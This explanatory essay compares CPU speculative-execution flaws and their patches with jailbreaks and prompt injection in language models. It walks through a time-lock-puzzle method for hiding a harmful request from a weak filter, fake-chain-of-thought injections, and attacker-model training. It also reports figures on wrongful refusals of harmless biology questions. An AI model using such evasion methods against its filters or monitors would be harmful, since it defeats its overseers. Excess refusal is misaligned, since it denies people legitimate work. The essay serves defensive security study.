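P₋ produces badly behaved text and P₊ produces well-behaved text. The weight on P₋ before any prompt is α, and safety training makes it small. A prompt changes the weights because a model continues text in the style of what it has read, so a prompt that resembles text from P₋ increases the weight on P₋. Each sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋, so β is a lower bound on the average rate of this shift.

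It follows that there is a prompt of about

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's behaviour to within ε of the bad part's level. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. Take 18, which corresponds to a bad part with a weight of one in 66 million, along with β = 5 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making the bad part another 160,000 times rarer raises log 1/α to 30, and the attacker then needs seven sentences. Choosing the best of n answers adds only log n to the bracket.

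A model's final step gives every token at least some probability, so it is easy to accept that α is above zero. But the theorem also requires the bad part to stay bad whatever the prompt contains, and to remain distinguishable from the good part as the text grows. A model could produce an occasional harmful sentence without containing a part that meets these conditions.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model to check, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and drew prompts from the copy. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences of these prompts, close to what their fitted curve predicted, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from behaviours such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which developers guard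 against much less heavily than help with weapons.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes or steers the model's internals while it runs, and that the attacker can write a long enough prompt. Wolf and colleagues mention internal steering and limits on prompt length as possible ways around the result. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to one approach, making bad behaviour rare and then leaving the model alone.

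### Messages that a cheap filter cannot detect

The second argument is about filters, separate programs that inspect prompts before the model receives them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the maker multiplies two secret primes to get n and picks a starting number. The solver's task is to square that number t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n each time. With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77, and squaring 2 ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker, who knows the primes, can get the answer faster by dividing the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and raising 2 to the remainder, 4, which gives 16. Real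 puzzles use very large primes and a large t, and cryptographers believe that without the primes nobody can do much better than squaring t times, even with many computers in parallel.

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and gets its answer by the shortcut.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer as the key.
3. A simple text generator normally picks its words with the help of random numbers. The attacker replaces these with the puzzle and the encrypted request, and the generator produces an innocent-looking prompt.
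4. The model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter with too little time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

The proof applies only if the filter is much weaker than the model. That is realistic, because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost, and its owner would then have to worry about attacks on the filter. The proof also requires a model that carries out step 4, which is less realistic. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that such a model exists, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. By comparison, Mcilroy and colleagues' argument about timing leaks covered nearly every optimisation in the processors people use.

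Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. This is a good reason to worry about prompts in codes or languages that a model can read but its filter cannot, though it doesn't show how often such prompts will succeed.

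Two further theorems cover filters of any practical strength, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key. They are more relevant to deliberately sabotaged models than to ordinary jailbreaks.

### Whether the hardness assumptions survive

Ball and colleagues' results depend on certain computations being hard. In late 2026, AI systems overturned some long-held beliefs about which computations are hard. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, with n variables takes time that grows as 2 to the power of a fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof.

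The refutation barely affects time-lock puzzles. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm still grows almost as fast as n, and theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the method gives nothing new for many other hard problems. An attacker could break the classic puzzle by finding the two primes, but methods for doing that in less than exponential time have existed for decades, and translating the task into 3-SAT would only add variables. Fortnow also expects, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat existing 3-SAT software in practice.

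A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) on 5 December is more worrying for the classic puzzle. The companies announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems. The classic puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, one of the oldest systems protecting the internet, so its security is now uncertain. Large quantum computers would break the puzzle even without these weaknesses.

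Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattices, the mathematics behind several newer encryption standards. In November, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Puzzles based on unstructured lattices therefore still look sound, but Guan and Montgomery note in *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography* that little theoretical work exists on functions that parallel computers cannot speed up, which all time-lock puzzles need.

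The theorem about a shared secret assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody has proved that they exist, but secure cryptography is impossible without them. They could not exist if P equalled NP, a question that was still open in December 2026. For a single hidden prompt, Ball and colleagues need no hardness assumption, because the attacker and the model can use their secret as a one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing can break.

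The argument against filters has probably held up over the year, with lattices as a safer basis for it than RSA. Its weak point is still its reliance on a specially built model.

### A flaw of language models or of current training

Some evidence suggests that the fault lies in how developers train models and format their input, in which case a different design might remove it. For jailbreaks, Ball and colleagues cite Qi and others (2024), who argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. This would explain why the suffix search can succeed by aiming only at the opening. If so, training that reached further into the response would remove the weakness that the search exploits. Ball and colleagues also cite Lee and others (2024), who found that one popular training method teaches a model to bypass its toxic knowledge without removing it. Neither result shows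 that a model has to work this way.

The most relevant evidence on prompt injection is the 2026 study of role confusion, whose probes showed that a model represents text by its style more than by its role markers. This supports David C's view of current models. It also suggests that the markers are weak because they appear only at the edges of a passage, while the style is present in every word.

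A developer could instead label every token. McHugh and colleagues describe a method from Preamble's patent that uses incompatible sets of tokens for trusted and untrusted text. The word "delete" would have one number when it came from the developer and another when it came from a web page. Ordinary software would assign the numbers before the model received the text, so an attacker could not forge a trusted token, a protection that today's formats lack.

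But a label doesn't provide the enforcement that comes with a permission bit. A circuit acts on the bit in the same way whatever the data contains (in Meltdown, it acted too late). A model would have to learn from examples not to follow instructions in untrusted tokens, and it might still follow them when an attack differed enough from those examples. McHugh and colleagues report that Yi and others, who changed the models themselves, cut successful attacks to nearly zero on their own benchmark without harming ordinary performance. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the defense works against known attacks.

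Another approach leaves the model unchanged and moves the separation outside it. CaMeL, a system that McHugh and colleagues also describe, uses an interpreter to keep untrusted text from changing which steps the program takes. This isolation boundary doesn't make the model harder to confuse, but it limits what the model can do when confused.

On present evidence, prompt injection is class-wide among language models that take instructions and data in one sequence and learn from examples which parts to obey. The models in general use work this way. It is unknown whether all useful language models must, and a developer who assumes they must may give up on designs that would help. Universal suffixes seem to depend more on current training methods, although jailbreaks in ordinary language may well outlast them.

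### No exact rule to break

The comparison with processors is weakest when it comes to rules. When Meltdown or Spectre leaks a byte, everyone can agree on what went wrong: the kernel's memory was off limits, or x had to be below 16. Engineers could write the missing requirement into the specification and test a new chip against it.

"The model should have refused" is not a rule of this kind. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and deciding this sometimes took human judgement. They also expected that their list of forbidden requests might have to change as developers changed their policies. An answer to a chemistry question can be appropriate for a student but dangerous to give to someone else who asks in the same words.

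Saying the model should have ignored that text is not much better. The violation is obvious in the CV example, but it is less clear when a user asks an assistant to deal with an email that asks for last month's invoice to be sent to a new address. The user may want the invoice sent, or the request may be fraud, and the text can be identical in both cases.

Both impossibility arguments fill this gap with an assumption. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filtering a model's answers assumes an oracle that correctly rates how harmful each answer is, but that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Both arguments depend on a definition of harm, and nobody has one that a developer could put into a test.

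A developer therefore cannot demonstrate a fix the way a chip company can. A thousand failed attacks are evidence only about those thousand, and there is no complete rule for checking the rest. Two companies may also disagree on whether a reported output is a flaw.

For prompt injection, developers can get around this by writing exact rules for actions instead of text. Nobody can define every sentence an assistant should ignore, but a developer can specify that the assistant must not send mail to a new address once it has read a message from a stranger. David C quotes a more general rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. Ordinary software can enforce such a rule, and a tester can check whether it holds. No equivalent rule works for jailbreaks when the harm lies in the answer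 itself, because the only action to forbid would be replying.

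## Mitigation and fix in processors, 2018 to 2026

A fix removes the cause of a flaw, so that no attack of that kind is possible. A mitigation makes exploitation harder, rarer or less harmful but leaves the cause in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all available mitigations have been applied. By these definitions, chip makers have fixed the original Meltdown in new processors but have only mitigated Spectre.

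A mitigation can work perfectly in one place. For example, a barrier next to a vulnerable bounds check stops Spectre variant 1 at that check, but the processor still executes instructions speculatively everywhere else.

### Separate page tables and the first patches

Operating systems responded to Meltdown by keeping two sets of address tables for each program. While the program runs, the processor uses a set that omits almost all of the kernel, so a forbidden read has no physical location to read from and no value to leak. When the program calls the kernel, the processor switches to the full set. Separating the tables blocks the original attack almost entirely, but it is a mitigation because affected chips still check permissions too late. It doesn't help against Spectre, in which the kernel reads its own memory through the full tables.

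Each switch takes time, so programs that call the kernel more often slow down more. Dave Hansen, the Intel engineer who proposed the Linux patches in 2017, said a typical slowdown was 5 percent and the worst he had seen was about 30 percent, in a networking test.

Microsoft's early patches for 64-bit Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 made machines with Intel processors less secure than before. According to *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, an alert from the US government agency CISA, the researcher Ulf Frisk found that the January and February 2018 versions let any program both read and write kernel memory, whereas Meltdown allowed only reading. A program that can write to kernel memory can take over the machine, and another researcher published code that gave an ordinary user an administrator's command line. Microsoft had to issue another patch to fix the flaw.

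Intel's unstable update changed its processors' microcode, the low-level instructions inside a chip that its maker can revise. Manion also lists the AMD machines that would not boot, Lenovo computers that could stop working under SUSE Linux, Dell computers that behaved unpredictably and a VPN program that could not connect. Some antivirus software clashed with Microsoft's patch, so Microsoft asked antivirus companies to set a marker on compatible machines. Machines without the marker received none of Microsoft's later fixes. Manion blames these problems on the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, short notice.

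He advised users to consider whether they needed the updates. The danger was greatest on machines where several people run code, such as cloud servers, and individual users might gain little from patching. He warned operators of industrial control systems not to install anything without significant testing. The NSA's *Updated Guidance for Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors* (January 2019) reported that vendors had resolved the side effects of the first patches, but that researchers were still finding related flaws.

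### Barriers, masks and retpolines

Programmers can protect a bounds check against variant 1 with a barrier, usually the LFENCE instruction on Intel and AMD chips. LFENCE makes later reads wait until the processor has finished earlier instructions. In the two-line example from the original Spectre paper, the processor would find that the check had failed before it could read position 4,000, and so would not read it. Mcilroy and colleagues point out that Intel designed LFENCE to order memory reads rather than to stop speculation, and that outsiders cannot audit what else the chip does while it waits.

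Putting barriers everywhere slows programs down. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 300 percent on a standard set of test programs, so they take about four times as long to run. Kernel and compiler developers therefore place barriers only where they expect an attack, and any place they overlook stays vulnerable.

Masking slows a program less. It lets the processor predict but makes a wrong prediction harmless. The program calculates 1 if the requested position is valid and 0 if it isn't, then multiplies the position by the result. In the example, 4,000 × 0 = 0, so even after a wrong prediction the processor reads only position 0 of the list. An attacker can't get around the mask by training the predictor, because the processor does the multiplication instead of predicting its result. But a mask changes nothing when the program runs correctly, so a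 compiler may remove it as useless. This happened in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, when an optimisation added by an engineer accidentally deleted masks that an earlier stage had inserted.

Masks and barriers on bounds checks also do not stop attacks that involve no bounds check. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) gives the example of a kernel routine that receives a command, an address and a number x. If the command is A, the routine moves x into the register that held the address. If the command is B, it reads memory at the address in that register. No command is both A and B, so a correct run never treats x as an address. But an attacker can train the processor to predict that both conditions are true. The processor then moves x into the register, reads whatever is stored at x and leaves a trace in the cache.

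Barriers can't stop variant 2, since an attacker who chooses where the processor jumps can skip them. Developers instead replaced indirect jumps with retpolines, short instruction sequences that reach the same destination through a return instruction. The processor predicts returns using a separate record called the return stack buffer. The retpoline first puts a harmless address at the top of this buffer, and the processor speculates from there until the real destination arrives. This protection depends on the processor always using the buffer to predict returns.

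Microcode updates offered another control, Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS), which limits how much predictions learned in an ordinary program can affect the kernel. VMware describes retpolines as having a much smaller effect on performance than IBRS. Newer Intel and AMD chips apply an improved version of IBRS automatically.

### Chrome and the process boundary

A browser runs code from any website the user visits, so Chrome needed protection within a single process as well as between programs. Google made JavaScript's clocks less precise and disabled shared memory between threads, because a script could use a counting thread as a clock. Web developers lost a useful feature, and Mcilroy and colleagues' argument about clocks implies that these changes only slowed attackers down.

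The team also built protections into V8 and measured their cost, mostly with the JavaScript benchmark Octane.

| Protection in V8 | What it blocks | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier on every branch | Variant 1 | 180% |
| Retpoline for every indirect jump | Variant 2 | 52% |
| Masked array positions | Attacks on array bounds checks | 10% |
| Masked reads after every check | Variant 1, including confusion between types | 19% |
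| Masked indirect jumps, with the optimising compiler off | Variant 1 through indirect jumps | 12% |
| Masked memory access in WebAssembly | Reads outside a program's own memory | 10–20% |

V8 masked reads after every check by reserving a register that held 1 while the processor was on the right path and switched to 0 after a wrong guess. It combined the address of each read with this value, so a read on the wrong path went to address 0. Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof that this stops variant 1 in their model of a processor if address 0 holds no secret. The protection fails against variant 2, which can send the processor into code that never updates the register.

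Variant 4, speculative store bypass, was even harder to mitigate, because a correctly written safety check can still operate on stale data. The team wrote that it "defeats everything we could think of". Protecting only one kind of temporary storage would have required redesigning the last stage of V8's compiler, which might have taken years, with no guarantee of covering everything. The browser also contained millions of lines of C++ outside V8 that would have needed protection.

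Google shipped some of these mitigations in Chrome 64 to 67, then made site isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes, its main defence. A script can still build a universal read gadget, but the gadget can read only the memory of its own process. Google estimated in 2018 that site isolation increased memory use by about 10 to 13 percent.

Site isolation is an isolation boundary because the operating system and the processor's memory hardware enforce it from outside the JavaScript engine. It doesn't fix Spectre, and data within a process remains exposed. It also depends on other mitigations, because Meltdown or a variant 2 attack between processes could otherwise get around it. But Chrome's engineers no longer had to find every dangerous check in their own code, because they could rely on the separation between processes that chip makers and operating-system developers already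 had to maintain for every program.

Separate processes can also make other mitigations less necessary. Linux once disabled indirect branch prediction by default for programs that used a common sandbox, which slowed Firefox significantly. Windows and macOS did not appear to do this. A Mozilla engineer argued for dropping the protection, especially after Firefox had its own version of site isolation.

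Cloudflare took the opposite approach from Chrome. Its Workers service, which runs customers' scripts near their users, puts thousands of customers in one process so that scripts start quickly. Cloudflare kept this design but froze the clock during execution, banned threads and shared memory, and built a detector that moved suspicious scripts into their own processes. An earlier attack had leaked only 120 bits per hour, and the designers assumed that any attack would be too slow to steal much in the 30 seconds a script could run.

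Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, disproved that assumption on Cloudflare's production system. Their script got the time from another machine over an open network connection. A Cloudflare feature let the script run for more than 20 hours and helped them place it in the same process as its victim. The network traffic also raised one of the hardware counts the detector used, which hid the signs of an attack.

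The researchers stole a login token from their own test script at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16 percent accuracy. At that speed, stealing a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds, down from more than two hours. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. It improved the detector and added a boundary inside the process, using a processor feature that gives each customer's memory its own protection key. Canella and colleagues had shown in 2018 that some Intel chips could speculatively ignore such keys, so this boundary also depends on the processor.

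### What the variants got past

After the speculative store bypass flaw was disclosed in May 2018, chip makers added a switch that makes reads wait for earlier writes. Intel and AMD left it off by default. Davoli and colleagues found that turning it on slowed their benchmarks of cryptographic code by up to 56 percent.

Foreshadow followed in August 2018. It broke the assumption that a processor will not use memory that the page tables mark as absent. Affected Intel chips briefly used data at the address left in an entry marked absent if that data was in the nearest cache, so separate page tables were no defence. *SoK* (Hu, He and Lee, 2023) lists versions that crossed the boundaries around the operating system, virtual machines, and enclaves, which are protected regions of memory that even the operating system should not be able to read.

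The attacks disclosed in May 2019, including RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout, read data from small buffers that hold values on their way to or from memory. Defenders had concentrated on limiting which addresses a program could reach, but these buffers could hold another program's data regardless of those limits. Minkin and colleagues found that Intel chips with a hardware fix for Meltdown were more vulnerable to Fallout than older chips.

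Operating systems began clearing the buffers when switching between programs and the kernel. Clearing alone doesn't protect two programs running on the same core at the same time. According to *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022), full protection requires clearing the buffers very often and pausing the other program on the core, which slows the system too much for realistic use.

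In August 2023, Daniel Moghimi of Google published Downfall, an attack that leaked data through an instruction for collecting values from scattered memory addresses. It worked on Intel chips with hardware defences against the 2019 attacks, so those defences had not covered every internal buffer. Intel said its microcode update could slow some workloads by up to 50 percent.

#### Attacks on return prediction

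Retpolines worked as a defense until July 2022, when Retbleed showed that attackers could manipulate the prediction of returns. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan) explains that some Intel chips fell back on a different predictor when the return stack buffer ran empty, and that AMD chips could mistake a return for another kind of jump. Retbleed's discoverers measured overheads of 14 percent for AMD's patch and 39 percent for Intel's.

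AMD's patch sent every return in the kernel through one central return instruction and reset that instruction's prediction whenever the kernel started running. Inception defeated this patch in 2023 by making the processor predict a function call where the code contained none. The predicted call put the attacker's address into the return stack buffer after the reset. AMD responded with Safe RET, which puts a harmless address at the top of the buffer just before each return.

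Trujillo and Yan got past Safe RET in 2026 by attacking the few instructions between the cleaning and the return. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the processor, and with careful timing the interrupt sometimes arrives in that gap. While the processor runs the kernel's interrupt code, the attacker uses Inception to contaminate the buffer again. In the system call they chose, the interrupt hit the gap under usable conditions only about 2 percent of the time, so they ran the attack on all eight cores at once.

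On an AMD Zen 2 machine with the latest mitigations, researchers read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97 percent accuracy. In five of ten attempts, they found the file that holds the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The attempts took 18 minutes on average.

The vendors disagreed about whether this residual risk required action. AMD planned a kernel patch, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Linux now includes one dated June. Intel confirmed the behaviour on its chips and paid a bounty but did not consider a mitigation necessary, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors". Arm said it does not actively protect against this category of attack. Trujillo and Yan warn that one alternative, flushing the predictors each time the kernel starts, would greatly slow machines.

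#### Attacks on predictor isolation

Another series of attacks targeted the automatic separation between predictions made for programs and those made for the kernel. The separation covered the predicted destinations of jumps, but not the record of recent jumps that the processor uses to choose among them.

| Attack | What defenders had assumed | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Branch History Injection (2022) | Programs could not influence the kernel's predictions through the shared record of jumps | Stop ordinary users loading small programs, called eBPF, into the kernel |
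| Native Branch History Injection (2024) | The attack needed one of those small programs | Clear or isolate the record when the kernel starts running |
| Training Solo (2025) | The harmful training had to come from outside the kernel | Clear the record after users' filters run in the kernel, and add a new barrier instruction |
| Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | The processor finished recording a program's jumps before it switched to the kernel | Correct the microcode |
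| VMScape (2025) | Existing protections kept virtual machines from influencing predictions in the host's own software | Flush the predictors after a virtual machine runs |

Training Solo is the hardest of these attacks to stop through isolation, because an attacker can get the kernel to train its own predictions, which even perfect separation between programs and the kernel would not prevent. VMScape was unusually practical. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* notes that earlier attacks on virtual machines assumed that the attacker had already installed malware on the host, which VMScape did not require. VMScape's discoverers at ETH Zurich reported small slowdowns from two of the patches: up to 2.7 percent on one generation of Intel chips for Branch Privilege Injection, and about 1 percent in common uses for VMScape.

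Branch Target Reuse, a variant 2 attack made public in September 2026, exploits just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) says that the attack targets compilers in browsers, language runtimes and the operating system's kernel. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) says that it can leak the administrator's password hash within minutes.

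Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64508* describes a Linux patch that appears to address this attack. When the kernel puts new code where old code used to be, the processor may still hold predictions from the old code, so the patch flushes them first. The mistake was to assume that deleting a program also removes its effect on whatever replaces it.

### Why speculation remains, and what could replace the patches

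Programs took about three to four times as long in the barrier tests, which gives a rough idea of how much speed speculation adds. The tests used chips designed to speculate, so a chip designed without speculation might lose less speed. Still, a maker that gave up even a fraction of that speed would be at a serious disadvantage against competitors who kept it.

Processor makers have instead added more kinds of prediction. Apple's M2 and M3 chips predict the addresses or values of some memory reads, and Schwarzl and colleagues cite attacks that used these predictions to take sensitive data from Safari and Chrome. New competitors also use speculation. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that processors from SiFive and T-Head are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. Researchers read kernel memory on a T-Head chip at 338 bytes per second.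 Software defences developed for other processors since 2018 do not transfer directly to these chips.

Redesigned processors have helped most against Meltdown and related attacks. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) compared several generations of processors and found that hardware fixes had cut the overhead of mitigations tenfold for work that uses the operating system heavily. The overhead for JavaScript stayed roughly the same, because engines still had to mitigate Spectre variant 1 and speculative store bypass in software.

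Researchers have proposed many designs that go further. Hu and colleagues review 20 hardware defences and related features published between 2018 and 2021. They divide an attack into six steps: set up the processor, delay the permission check, access the secret, use it in a calculation, send it by leaving a trace, and receive it by measuring the trace. Each defence stops the attack at one of these steps. In the earlier example, a defence could keep the processor from reading the secret 83, from using it to choose a place in array2, or from leaving that place in the cache.

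These designs can protect existing software without changes to it. But blocking only the familiar trace in the cache is risky. In speculative interference, a 2020 attack that Hu and colleagues describe, discarded work changes the timing of instructions that the program does run. Preventing the processor from using the secret at all is safer but delays more instructions.

Davoli and colleagues propose a more selective method, a new instruction called dfence. In the two-line example, a programmer would apply it to the value read from array1. The processor could still read 83 early but could not pass it to the next instruction until the bounds check was complete. The check would fail, and the processor would discard 83 before the value affected the cache.

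Dfence slowed Proteus, a research processor, by an average of under 1 percent on cryptographic code in which programmers had labelled the secrets. Ordinary software might need many more protected values. The design deals with variant 1 and attacks based on speculative store bypass but relies on other defences against variant 2. It is still the most promising proposal here for code that handles a few known secrets, because it slows the code little and stops the leak whatever the attacker planned to measure.

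Davoli and colleagues also wrote a checker that accepts a program only if its dfence instructions are in the right places, and they proved that the accepted programs are secure in their model. The guarantee requires chip makers to state which instructions can leak their inputs. Intel and AMD already publish lists of instructions whose timing does not depend on data, so it is realistic to ask them for a fuller statement. It would provide some of the information that Hill and colleagues found missing from processor specifications.

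Other tools check existing code. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) describes Spectector, which looks for pairs of starting states that an observer could tell apart only because the processor speculates. The observer sees which addresses the program reads and writes and where it jumps. For variant 1, Spectector treats every branch as mispredicted, so its result does not depend on the details of a particular predictor. In a masked version of the Spectre example, the read on the wrong path goes to the same address whatever the secret is, and Spectector confirms that the masking works.

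Spectector can also analyze combinations of different kinds of speculation, which matters because some programs leak only when two predictions fail together. But Fabian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the chip companies knows exactly how current processors speculate, and new processors add mechanisms. A proof covers only the mechanisms in its model, so one completed before Inception would have had no reason to account for processors predicting function calls where the code contains none.

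### How long patches and boundaries lasted

Retpolines protected Intel machines for about four and a half years. AMD's patch for Retbleed lasted about 13 months, and Safe RET lasted about two and a half years before Trujillo and Yan reported their attack. Chrome deployed site isolation widely in 2018, and it remains the browser's main protection against Spectre. Comparing these patches with site isolation isn't entirely fair, because researchers have concentrated on the Linux kernel and a patch fails as soon as one person finds a way around it. Still, Chrome's engineers could not build complete protections within a process, and Cloudflare's attempt to do without a process boundary failed.

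The strongest boundaries kept secrets out of the attacker's address space. Cleaning or separating the predictors was less reliable, because the kernel and ordinary programs still shared much of the same hardware. The Linux Plumbers talk proposed applying the stronger method inside the kernel through address space isolation, which keeps sensitive memory inaccessible unless the kernel needs it. One boundary could then protect against several variants, including some not yet found.

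Attacks have also got past the boundaries between programs. Foreshadow and the 2019 attacks crossed them directly, and the 2021 Spook.js attack worked because Chrome still put some related websites in the same process. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an attack that took data from another process on recent Intel chips, because faulty microcode left some predictions in place after an instruction that was supposed to erase them. Intel could repair that instruction with a microcode update, without asking every developer to search their programs for vulnerable code.

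## Mitigation and fix in language models

Every defence now in use against prompt injection and jailbreaks is a mitigation. During 2026 developers made attacks on the best models much less likely to succeed, but no developer removed the cause. Some defences train the model to resist hostile text. Others add classifiers, which are separate models that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Isolation boundaries use ordinary software to limit what the model can reach, without changing the model itself.

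### Training the model

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in a web page or email. They give the model conflicting instructions, such as a user's request and a web page containing an instruction to ignore the user, and reward it for obeying the higher-ranked one.

Adversarial training uses hostile examples from a program that searches for whatever currently works. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described a large effort of this kind, built around a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models:

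1. OpenAI builds simulated tasks in which an agent reads outside material. Each task specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how the defending model responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task, so it cannot win by refusing everything.
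4. Both sides learn from the results. As the defenders improve, old tricks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.
5. OpenAI uses the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training its next public model.

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, after which it failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

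An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new type of attack called "fake chain of thought". The name suggests text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which would fit the finding that models recognise a role more by its style than by its markers. These attacks worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the attacks still sometimes work even though the developer knows about them.

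Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

Safety training in biology had a clearer drawback. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes a test of how models handle biology questions. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3 percent of the most dangerous requests, while GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol both did so for 99.8 percent. But wrongful refusals of harmless biology questions also rose, from 1.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2 percent for Astra and 3.6 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Across a wider range of topics, OpenAI found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, so the extra refusals seem to affect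 mainly people who work near a forbidden subject.

### Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to defend against jailbreaks. Staff write a list of permitted kinds of content, such as ordinary chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as chemical weapons. A language model turns the list into a large set of sample requests and answers, and rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses these samples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other rescores the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

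The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7 percent. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

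Checking the model's answer helps with a weakness of prompt filters that Ball and colleagues identified. A weak filter may be unable to decrypt an encrypted request, but if the model answers in plain language, the second classifier can check the answer. An attacker can respond by asking for an encrypted answer as well.

Classifiers can also check the material an agent reads for injections. A detector such as PromptGuard throws out any email or document it flags (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). This stops the attack, but the agent also loses whatever it needed from that document. An attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work could add a suspicious line to a genuine message so that the detector throws it out.

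OpenAI also monitors its agents. Whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses a tool, another system checks for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its user's interests. OpenAI says these checks take significant computing power but gives no figure.

### Boundaries outside the model

The simplest boundary is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre advises against giving privileged tools to a model that reads email from outsiders. An injection may still succeed against such a model, but the model can then do little.

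Many agents must both read email and use tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build them. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses all its actions, in order, before reading anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's appointments to a manager. A malicious calendar entry could change what the email says, but it could not add a second email or change the recipient.

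CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), moves the separation outside the model and also protects the data that passes between steps. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

1. The main model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the name, fetches the document and sends it.
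2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which reads the notes but has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to see it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it, and require the user's approval for anyone else.

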